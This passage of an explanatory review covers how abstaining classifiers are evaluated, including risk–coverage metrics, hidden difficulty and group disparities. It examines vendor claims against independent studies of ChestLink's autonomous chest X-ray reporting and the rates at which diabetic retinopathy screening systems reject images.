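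They also found a real counterpart to P and Q on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, all among its most confident answers, did most of the harm to its AURC. The photographs behind those few errors turned out to have ambiguous or wrong labels. AURC can therefore give the most weight to apparent errors that are really mistakes in the test set.

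Neither number, in its usual form, reflects how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) describes two systems that make the same two errors, one serious and one minor, but swap the confidence ranks of those errors. The system that is more confident in its serious error does more harm at strict thresholds. Both systems have the same AURC, and they would tie on any other score that uses only the order of right and wrong answers.

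### The threshold in use

A hospital that installs a classifier will run it at one threshold. An average over all thresholds includes many that nobody would choose, such as one where the classifier answers a single case. If P and Q each answer three of the ten cases, P gets one wrong and Q gets none. If they each answer six, P still has one error but Q has three. Q is therefore better for a user who needs only 30% coverage, and P is better for one who needs 60%, whatever their AURC or AUGRC.

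*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) shows from its own experiments that an abstention rule can have a good area under the risk–coverage curve because it does best at 50–70% coverage, yet be inferior at 80%. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), which concerns automatic checkers in the training of language models, states that an area must not replace a table of the risk and coverage at each threshold. At its strictest threshold, the risk was only 1.1%, but coverage fell below the required minimum in every training run.

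Traub and colleagues largely agree. For a system in use, they recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold. AUGRC is for people developing methods, who don't yet know what threshold will be used. If some coverage levels are clearly irrelevant, they suggest averaging only over the others. Stating whether a report is for users or developers resolves much of the dispute.

Recent papers often report more than one measure. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports AURC and selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC.

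Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison at fixed coverage levels in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. An ensemble, which averages the confidence of several networks, always ranked first on error rate, but it was statistically indistinguishable from many other methods, in a leading group of 8 to 14. They concluded that no method was a clear winner, and that earlier claims of superiority had relied on too few datasets.

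On tasks with two classes, every method fell short of its target coverage in roughly half of the tests, though usually by very little. A report should therefore give both the target coverage and the coverage the system achieved.

### Why real curves fall short of the ideal one

Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network classified about 93.5% of the photographs correctly, so it could have answered that many without an error if its confidence score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. With its actual score, 2.6% of its answers were wrong when it answered 90% of the photographs.

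Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this shortfall the selective-classification gap. They derive an upper limit on it, which is the sum of five terms:

- *Noise in the data:* some cases are ambiguous, and no classifier could reliably predict their labels.
- *Limits of the model:* it may be too simple to capture the best available rule.
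- *Ranking errors:* the confidence score puts some wrong answers above right ones.
- *Chance:* a finite test set gives an imprecise measurement.
- *Everything else:* this includes imperfect training and data that have changed since training.

Each term suggests a different remedy, such as collecting repeated labels for noisy cases or using a larger model. But one change can shrink several terms, so they do not divide the gap into separate shares. For example, a better model often ranks its answers better too.

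Recalibrating the confidence score is a common remedy, but it helps little because the usual methods barely change how the answers rank by confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on images of the gut with different resolutions from those in its training set. Rescaling cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to under 4, but the classifier was no better at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

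The ranking can fail completely on unfamiliar data. Pugnana and colleagues gave 16 of their methods images made of random pixels, which a good system should always decline. No method declined all the images on every dataset. The best method answered 22% of them on average, and on one dataset most of the methods answered nearly all of them.

### Testing whether abstention hides difficulty

Researchers can draw a whole curve because they have the answers a system gives when it isn't allowed to abstain. A buyer often sees only the system's outputs at the vendor's threshold, where high accuracy may reflect easy cases. The buyer can check for this in three ways.

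The most direct way to compare classifiers that abstain at different rates is to make each one answer the cases it declined and score those answers. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) ran one image classifier at two abstention thresholds. The stricter version scored 0.06 higher on the cases it answered, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its coverage was 20 percentage points lower. It looked better only because it declined more cases, since both versions gave the same answers when forced to respond.

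A simulation compared a classifier that was right on 86% of its answers at 55% coverage with one that was right on 81% at 62% coverage. When both had to answer every case, the first was right on 86% and the second on 74%. These figures imply that the first was right on about 86% of the cases it had declined, and the second on about 63%.

An accuracy of 86% on declined cases is good if someone may have to fall back on the forced answers, for example when no specialist is available. But it also means the classifier gained nothing by declining 45% of its cases. For that reason, a score proposed by Condessa and colleagues counts wrong forced answers in a system's favour, while one from Choe and colleagues counts right ones. Reporting the accuracy on declined cases separately is safer than folding it into either score.

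An outsider may be unable to get the forced answers. If a system always declines a certain kind of case, its outputs don't show how it would have answered, and it could be arbitrarily bad at those cases. Choe and colleagues proved that an outsider can still estimate the overall accuracy if the test cases are independent of the training data and every case has some chance of getting an answer. For example, if a system answers a random one in five cases of some kind, the outsider can count each of those answers five times. Their method combines this weighting with a model that predicts the score from the case. They argue that in safety-critical uses, a rule may have to require systems to answer some randomly chosen cases.

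When even that is impossible, an evaluator can compare two systems on the cases that both answered. Suppose that, out of 10,000 cases, system X answers 5,000 and gets 50 wrong (1%), while system Y answers 8,000 and gets 240 wrong (3%). Both answered 4,500 of the same cases, and X makes 45 errors on these while Y makes 20. Y is more accurate on the shared cases, and its other 220 errors are all on cases that X declined. However, the shared cases tend to be easy, since both systems were confident enough to answer them, and the comparison can't show how X would have done on the cases it declined.

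The remaining check is to count the declined cases by class. Pugnana and colleagues did this on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods left that class with less than half the share of the answered cases that it had in the full dataset. For the worst method, its share was 0.375 times its share in the full dataset.

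For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. At 70% coverage, a system with that ratio would answer 700 cases, of which only about 53 would be patients with the disease. It would decline 74% of the sick patients and 19% of the healthy ones. Answering "healthy" every time would be wrong for 20% of all patients but only 7.5% of those 700, so the system could report a low error rate without being able to detect the disease. Two methods designed for imbalanced data kept the classes close to their original proportions, though one had a significantly higher error rate than the leading methods at some coverage levels.

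In the endoscopy study, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues split their gut images at random into training and test sets, and the classifier made no errors on the 25% of test images it was most confident about (about 340). In the test with different resolutions, 15% of its answers were wrong at the same coverage. That version had only 837 images for training and validation, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. Most of the images the classifier answered were normal, and the 75% it declined contained most of the abnormal ones.

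### Groups that gain less from abstention

Cases with the same class label can differ in difficulty. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading clue that usually accompanies the right answer. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for drains and other devices instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

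The team divided each dataset into groups by label and clue, trained ordinary networks, and followed each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage often gained little:

- On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
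- On CelebA, where the task is to classify celebrities' hair colour, the worst group became less accurate as coverage fell. This group is typically blond men, who made up under 1% of the training photographs.
- On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Declining uncertain cases can lower a group's accuracy on the cases that remain. We can score each answer by its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold then removes the scores closest to zero. If a group's scores follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, 31% of its answers are right at full coverage. At a threshold of 1, only 18% of the remaining answers are right, because more of the curve lies below −1 than above +1. If the centre is +0.5 instead, accuracy rises from 69% to 82%. Jones and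 colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below.

They also compared each network with an imaginary system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but chose them without regard to group. The real networks did much worse on the worst group, which had a disproportionate number of confident errors. Training the networks to do well on their worst group removed most of the problem, and abstention then improved that group's accuracy too. But this training requires group labels for the training data, which are not always available.

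Later studies have found similar gaps in models other than those 2020 networks. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) examined income prediction with a method that declines the most uncertain cases. Among the cases it answered, the false-negative rate (the share of actual positives it missed) differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. A method that also declined predictions it flagged as unfair reduced the largest difference to 20 points, but improved overall performance slightly less.

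Abstention rates can differ between groups without unfair treatment. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. At 80% coverage, the models declined 19–22% of cases for every gender group, but 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. The rates probably differ by school year because older pupils get harder questions. If so, the difference should largely disappear among questions of equal difficulty.

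A model tends to be less certain about members of small groups because it has few examples of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) therefore proposes abstaining only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers, and relying on broader groups when data are scarce. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates that an institution can also use abstention to discriminate deliberately, by training a model to be artificially uncertain about people the institution would rather not serve.

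*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a tool that advises judges on sentencing and abstains more often for women and people from racialised communities. Judges therefore sentence these defendants without the tool's advice more often, which may help or hurt them depending on how good the judges' unaided decisions are.

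## Chest X-rays: a claim of zero clinically relevant errors

Hospitals that buy such a classifier often have little information about it besides the vendor's published figures. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced that ChestLink, its program for reading chest X-rays, had made no clinically relevant errors in pilot use. Three later studies give enough numbers to judge what that claim could mean.

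ChestLink can report only that an image is normal. When its confidence is high enough, it *clears* the image, meaning it writes the final report without a radiologist. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the program leaves an image to the hospital's radiologists if it detects the slightest sign of an abnormality. Oxipit limits it to reporting normal images because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history while the program has only the image.

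ChestLink can therefore be wrong only by clearing an abnormal image. Its *sensitivity* is the share of abnormal images that it does not clear, and its *specificity* is the share of normal images that it clears. An abnormal image that ChestLink declines counts towards its sensitivity even if the radiologist then misses the abnormality, so a program that declined everything would have a sensitivity of 100%. The selective risk is the share of ChestLink's "normal" reports that are wrong, which is different from both measures.

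### The 2022 claim

ChestLink received its CE mark, which shows that a product complies with European Union law, in March 2022. Oxipit's press release on the approval, *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, said that the program had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot hospitals over more than a year, and that its 99% sensitivity had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" there. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) added that ChestLink might automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeated the 500,000 figure and the claim of zero clinically relevant errors.

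The 500,000 images are those presented to ChestLink, and the claim leaves out how many it cleared. If it cleared 15% to 40%, that would be 75,000 to 200,000 images. If someone had checked even 75,000 cleared images and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.004%, far below what later studies could establish. If they had checked only 2,000 and found none, the bound would be 0.15%.

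The claim also leaves out how many cleared images anyone checked. During the pilots the program's reports were provisional, and HospiMedica wrote that Oxipit's medical staff and the hospitals' radiologists validated them. According to Oxipit's product page, ChestLink runs in the background at this stage, the software compares its "normal" reports with the radiologists' reports, and the two teams analyse any mismatches. A tumour that both the radiologist and ChestLink overlook would not produce a mismatch.

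The claim also leaves "clinically relevant" undefined. If 200,000 of the 500,000 images were abnormal, a sensitivity of 99% would mean that ChestLink cleared about 2,000 abnormal images. There could then be zero relevant errors only if all of those abnormalities were trivial, or if the checks missed the serious ones. In an earlier release, Oxipit claimed "zero false negative cases" at its pilot sites, which would mean a sensitivity of 100%, but gave the sensitivity only as higher than 99%. The later wording is easier to defend, but readers cannot test it without knowing who decided which errors were relevant, and by what rule.

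### 1,701 cleared images in Oulu

In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) supply most of the missing numbers for the Finnish city of Oulu. They ran ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays of primary care patients there. They excluded children, pregnant women, poor-quality images and any image not taken from back to front. This left 9,579 cases, of which 4,644 were normal by the study's final standard.

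ChestLink cleared 1,701 of the 9,579 images, a coverage of 17.8%. Of the cleared images, 1,692 were normal and nine were abnormal. Those nine errors were 0.53% of the cleared images (the selective risk) and 0.09% of all images (the undetected-failure rate). The paper's headline figures, sensitivity and specificity, are based on the same results but have different denominators. Sensitivity was 99.8% because ChestLink cleared only nine of the 4,935 abnormal images, and specificity was 36.4% because it cleared 1,692 of the 4,644 normal ones.

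Four of the nine patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slightly increased opacity in the lung, which might indicate mild pneumonia, and one had a little fluid around the lung. The team judged the effect on patient safety negligible. They found no critical misses, such as a lung mass or a collapsed lung. With no critical misses in 1,701 cleared images, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the risk of a critical miss, or 18 patients in every 10,000 cleared.

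That bound leaves room for serious errors of a kind that another program has made. Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dyer and colleagues in which a different algorithm cleared 584 images. Four of them had critical findings, including two lung masses. (That study's "error rate" of 0.33% was a share of all the images presented. Among the cleared images, 2.3% were wrong.)

The count of nine in Oulu is what remained after two rounds of exclusions. Oxipit's text-analysis software sorted the original radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and found 202 cases that ChestLink had cleared but the radiologist had apparently called abnormal. The software had misread 46 of those reports, which left 156 real disagreements. Two radiologists on the research team then reviewed the 156 images together and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable.

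If all 156 disagreements counted as errors, the selective risk would be 9.2% instead of 0.53%. Many of the dismissals look reasonable. A healed rib fracture, for example, needs no treatment. Others reflect a limit of ChestLink, which analysed only the frontal images. The team classified any finding visible only from the side as insignificant.

The review was also better suited to removing errors than to finding them. The team did not re-examine the roughly 1,540 cleared images that the original radiologist had also called normal. They read most of the reports by hand and re-examined eight images whose reports the software had wrongly sorted as normal. But if both the original radiologist and ChestLink had missed an abnormality, ChestLink's answer would count as correct, and the team had no CT scans or follow-up records that might have revealed the miss.

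One of the paper's five authors worked for Oxipit. In its summary of the study, Oxipit calls the work impartial and names only the other four authors.

### Every image re-read in Copenhagen

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink against a stricter standard, using X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Danish capital region. Thoracic radiologists read every image, without seeing the program's output according to AuntMinnie, and called an image normal only if it had no abnormality at all. They found 1,100 images abnormal, 617 of them critically so.

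ChestLink cleared 130 images, 120 normal and ten abnormal, so its coverage was 8.5%. Although its sensitivity was 99.1%, almost as high as in Oulu, it cleared so few images that the ten errors gave it a selective risk of 7.7%, or one wrong report in 13.

The higher share of sick patients accounts for only part of the difference from Oulu. With the sensitivity and specificity measured in Oulu, ChestLink would have cleared about 156 of the normal Danish images and two of the abnormal ones, for a selective risk of 1.3%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team counted as abnormal. The Danish risk of 7.7% is close to the 9.2% that Oulu would have had without the 147 dismissals.

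One of the ten errors was critical. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* quotes the team describing it as a subtle opacity that suggested pneumonia. One critical error in 130 cleared images is a rate of 0.8%, with an upper bound of about 3.6%, so the study is too small to give a precise rate for rare, serious misses. Yet AuntMinnie reported that Louis Plesner, who led the study, said in a news release that the team could not find one image on which the algorithm had made a "major mistake". He apparently did not count the critical miss as a major mistake, and a reader who saw only the news release would not have known about it.

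### Fifteen significant misses in Birmingham

A much larger study, from University Hospital Birmingham in England, compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. Sonam Vadera, a medical student there, presented it at a radiology conference in 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives the main figures. The clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821. ChestLink called 426 images normal that the clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant.

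Those denominators are not quite consistent. The 9,821 images are given as 26.5% of those that clinicians called normal, so they could not include the 426 that clinicians called abnormal. If 9,821 is the total number cleared, clinicians called 4.3% of cleared images abnormal, and 0.15% had a clinically significant error. If it counts only the images that both the system and the clinicians called normal, the total is 10,247, the first rate falls to 4.2%, and the error rate still rounds to 0.15%.

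*AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a supplement to a journal of the Royal College of Radiologists. Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the study, gave figures for a larger set of images in an interview with Oxipit. Of 140,000 eligible X-rays from one year, ChestLink cleared just under 15,000, or 10.5%. It disagreed with the original report in 4% of cases, and the figure fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them.

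Kale describes the 4% as a share of all 140,000 scans, but that would mean 5,600 disagreements, more than a third of the images ChestLink cleared. The 4% matches the conference figure if it is a share of the cleared images. In that case, about 150 of the cleared images still looked abnormal after the consultant's review.

| Study | Images cleared | Cleared images judged abnormal | Serious misses |
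|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu (Keski-Filppula and colleagues) | 1,701 of 9,579 (17.8%) | 9 (0.53%), after dismissing 147 | No critical misses |
| Copenhagen (Plesner and colleagues) | 130 of 1,529 (8.5%) | 10 (7.7%) | 1 critical (0.8%) |
| Birmingham (AuntMinnie) | 9,821 of 82,761 (11.9%) | 426 (4.3%), according to the original reports | 15 clinically significant (0.15%) |

The Birmingham result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 claim. At a rate of 0.15%, between 75,000 and 200,000 cleared images would include roughly 115 to 305 clinically significant errors. The pilots may have had easier patients or used a narrower definition of relevance. Otherwise, finding no errors would be unsurprising only if people had carefully checked about 2,000 cleared images or fewer.

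ChestLink's coverage was not near the upper end of the advertised 15% to 40% in any of the three studies. It reached the lower end only in Oulu, where the patients came from primary care and nearly half the images were normal.

### How often radiologists miss things

A program that replaces a radiologist's reading doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. Plesner and colleagues also graded the hospitals' original reports, which had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. The radiologists had missed 39 of 597 critical images. ChestLink's sensitivities were 99.1% and 99.8%.

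This comparison favors ChestLink because the radiologists had to give an answer on every image. ChestLink counted as catching 616 of the 617 critical abnormalities because it declined those images, which would have gone to the same radiologists who had missed 39. A fair comparison would require the radiologists' error rate on the 130 images that ChestLink cleared.

In a second Danish study, Plesner's group tested a different commercial tool on 1,961 patients. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release about the study from the Radiological Society of North America, includes the definitions that Oxipit's claim lacked. A missed finding was *critical* if the grading radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether somebody had already acted on it, or explicitly called for follow-up imaging. It was *clinically significant* if the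 radiologist would have expected some clinical action, and *insignificant* if it belonged in the report but called for no action. One radiologist graded all the misses without knowing whether they came from the tool or the original report.

The original reports missed 158 of the 1,231 images with a notable finding, about 13%, and 1.1% had critical misses. At thresholds that gave a sensitivity of 98% or more, the tool had fewer critical misses than the reports and correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable images. These figures imply that it cleared about 9% of all images at the strictest of these thresholds, with under 1% of those cleared wrongly, and about 21% at the loosest, with around 6% cleared wrongly. At a sensitivity of 95.4%, its critical miss rate was just over 1%, about the same as the radiologists', according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings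 on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*.

When the researchers lowered the threshold until the tool missed as many images as the reports had, its misses were more serious on average, a difference that counting misses without grading their severity would hide. Plesner suggested that radiologists interpret an image with the patient's condition in mind, so what they overlook tends to matter less. An automated reader would then need a higher sensitivity than a radiologist to avoid doing more harm.

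Other estimates of human error look much lower because they count only errors that somebody noticed and considered relevant. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a study at a general hospital and an oncology centre, used software to compare 25,104 X-rays with their reports. The software flagged 5,289 cases, and an outside radiologist judged that the reports for 47 of them, or 0.2% of all the X-rays, had left out clinically relevant findings. The radiologist spent about three seconds on each flagged case and saw none of the others, so the true rate may well be higher. Oxipit (2022) analysed more than 186,000 reports in a similar way and reported a clinically significant error rate of one in 552, or 0.18%.

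The 0.18% for humans covers every kind of image, whereas ChestLink's 0.15% in Birmingham covers only the 12% that were easiest for it, so the similar figures don't show that ChestLink is about as safe as a radiologist. That difference favors ChestLink, but the Birmingham comparison is also biased against it. Because the comparison used the clinicians' reports as the standard, it could count only errors that the clinicians had avoided, and ChestLink got no credit for catching anything they had missed. The comparison does measure the effect of handing over the work, which was one new clinically significant miss for every 655 readings saved.

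### Approvals and use since 2025

Hospitals and regulators still differ on whether to accept that trade-off. ChestLink's European certificate covers a standalone device for "chest X-ray analysis and reporting". *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a blog post from the consultancy Hardian Health, prefers the term partial autonomy, since the program reports only normal images.

Oxipit's chief executive, Peter Corscadden, acknowledged in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that Britain's rules on medical radiation do not currently allow autonomous reporting unless a hospital meets certain conditions. Corscadden wrote that concerns seemed to fade if a radiologist could sign off the report and the hospital had sound quality checks. Corscadden also cited a survey in which 33% of British radiology departments left some studies without a radiologist's report because they lacked capacity. For those images, the realistic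 alternative to ChestLink may be no specialist reading, which makes a small error rate much easier to accept.

The same article reports 99.9% specificity for Oxipit's software in removing normal cases. Under the Finnish and Danish teams' definitions, its specificity was 36.4% and 28.0%, respectively. The company's figure makes sense only if "normal" counts as the positive result, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity. A buyer who missed the switch might expect ChestLink to clear nearly every healthy patient.

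Kale told Oxipit that full deployment in Birmingham "might be a step too far at this point" and favoured a trial in the background first. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands first aimed, more ambitiously, to automate whole reports. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, this was premature because the software could not account for enough of the clinical context, and the hospital turned to ChestLink to separate normal images from abnormal ones.

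Oxipit says on its news page that its software autonomously reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays at a large public clinic in Lithuania, which handles more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. That is more than twice the share of normal images that ChestLink cleared in Oulu. The clinic's patients may be healthier, or the threshold may be looser, and a looser threshold would normally let more errors through. The coverage figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A Norwegian health trust also began a pilot in June 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the medical imaging company Sectra now owns ChestLink.

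Competing products have mostly entered use in a supporting role, with a human still reading every image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the American regulator cleared a new DeepHealth program for computer-aided detection, in which the software marks suspected abnormalities. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), in England, introduced another tool in August 2026 to help prioritise images for a clinician to review.

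### The readers who get the declined images

The images that ChestLink leaves for radiologists are more often abnormal than the full set. In Oulu, 52% of all images were abnormal, compared with 63% of the 7,878 that ChestLink declined. In Copenhagen, the share rose from 72% to 78%. Because ChestLink removes the easiest normal images, which are among the quickest to read, a 10% cut in the number of images probably saves radiologists less than 10% of their time.

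The change in the mix may also affect how well radiologists read the images. They might look harder because they expect more disease, or tire sooner because fewer cases are simple. Even a small effect would matter. If radiologists miss 6.5% of critical abnormalities, they would miss about 40 of the 617 in the Danish data without ChestLink. With ChestLink, they would miss about 40 of the 616 it declined, and ChestLink would miss one. If their miss rate on the declined images rose by one percentage point, they would miss about six more.

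Two experiments have tested how people respond when they know that a system has declined a case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, recruited 198 people online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI model had declined. The researchers varied whether a note beside each photograph stated that the model had declined it, and whether the note included the model's guess.

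People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing about the model. The researchers think that knowing about the deferral led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate. Seeing the model's guess made people less accurate overall. On photographs the model had got wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time when they saw the guess without the deferral notice, and about 50% of the time under the other conditions.

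These low scores are a reason not to assume that people do as well on declined cases as on ordinary ones. In earlier data from the same photograph collection, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus label about 96% of the time. That figure is not strictly comparable with these scores, because the participants were different and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model's guess was wrong on half of them. But an end-to-end estimate that used 96% for the declined photographs would clearly have been far too optimistic.

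In contrast, the newer experiment by Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more needed treatments when the model deferred. Hiding the model's misleading scores reduced unnecessary treatment, with clinicians treating 41% of the conditions that patients did not have, compared with 55% when they saw the scores. But it did not reduce missed treatments, which were 42% with the scores hidden and 41% with them visible. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

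The two results may differ because of what else was on the screen. In the Serengeti experiment, the model deferred on the whole photograph, while the clinicians in the other experiment still saw scores for the other possible diagnoses. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over to other tasks or levels of expertise. Neither experiment tested radiologists reading X-rays.

By default, ChestLink declines an image as a whole, like the Serengeti set-up. But Oxipit also offers to send the radiologist a preliminary report, a heat map or a label naming the suspected abnormality. With these options on, the radiologist sees the program's output for the images on which it had low confidence, and may be less likely to notice an abnormality that the program has not marked.

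## Retinal screening: images the system will not grade

When ChestLink declines an X-ray, a radiologist at the same hospital reads it, and the patient doesn't have to do anything. But screening for diabetic eye disease often takes place in clinics with no eye specialist. If the software declines a photograph there, the patient may have to travel to see someone who can examine the eye directly.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, can lead to blindness. Treatment works best in the early stages, but these usually cause no symptoms, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people who have noticed nothing wrong. If a photograph is too dark, blurred or incomplete, the grading software outputs "ungradable" or "insufficient quality". This is an abstention, although it is triggered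 by poor image quality rather than a low confidence score for the diagnosis.

### The trial behind the first approval

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial.

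The team enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took the pictures for IDx-DR. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and an independent centre graded these without seeing the system's output.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had a result from both the system and the reading centre. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these raw counts because of statistical adjustments. Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy, though none had the most advanced form.

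Of the other 73 people, 40 had no completed grade from the reading centre, and 33 had one but IDx-DR had rejected their photographs. The trial's "imageability" of 96.1% is therefore 819 out of 852. Ten of those 33 people (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of those the system graded. Because the group is so small, the true rate among people whose photographs are rejected could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

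Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis, which lowered the sensitivity to 80.7% and the specificity to 89.8%. It assumed that the system was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade, but it left out the 33 whom the system had declined, even though the reading centre knew which of them were ill.

Getting usable pictures from 96% of people took repeated attempts. Operators could try three times, then put in drops to widen the pupils and try three more times. Only 65% of participants had usable pictures after the first attempt, and nearly a quarter needed the drops.

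### More than a fifth of images rejected in Thailand

Conditions were harder for Google's system in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics there for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a distant ophthalmologist, who decided which patients needed an examination. According to Beede and colleagues, nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got results one to two weeks later. For images that looked abnormal, some nurses used instant messaging and got an answer within days or hours. The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

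The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains that Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a quality threshold. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a rejected picture, and slow internet connections added delays.

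Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone without a car or who could not easily take time off work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Previously, a specialist would have looked at the image before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger Thai trial of Google's system. The trial ran until March 2020, and regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral. That figure combines retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, low visual acuity and ungradable images, so readers can't tell from it how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph.

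### Recent rates outside the trials

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, did much worse in a German diabetes hospital than in its approval trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 inpatients examined in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of them, and the system classified the images from another 26.1% as unanalysable. Its coverage was therefore 63.4%.

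The hospital used no pupil-widening drops and did not let staff retake pictures that the system had rejected. The team chose these rules to imitate a busy practice without an ophthalmologist. The hospital's 63% coverage is very close to the 65% of people in the American trial whose pictures could be graded at the first attempt, so retakes and drops may explain much of the gap between the hospital's coverage and the trial's 96%.

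Practice also affected the share of examinations that were unanalysable. For one medical student, it fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) found that 26.7% of images from 1,589 participants in Liberia were ungradable. The researchers then excluded 232 people whose eye conditions prevented good pictures, and 11.7% of the remaining 1,357 had no gradable eye. If none of the excluded people had a gradable eye either, the figure for everyone screened would be about 25%. A clinic planning its referrals needs this figure more than the 11.7%, because it will also see people with those eye conditions.

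Bad photographs are also a problem in programmes that send pictures to a remote reader. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* reports that both eyes were gradable in only 70% of 2,756 patients, although 84% had at least one gradable eye. A rate of ungradable images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts images, eyes or patients.

### Three ways to count an ungradable photograph

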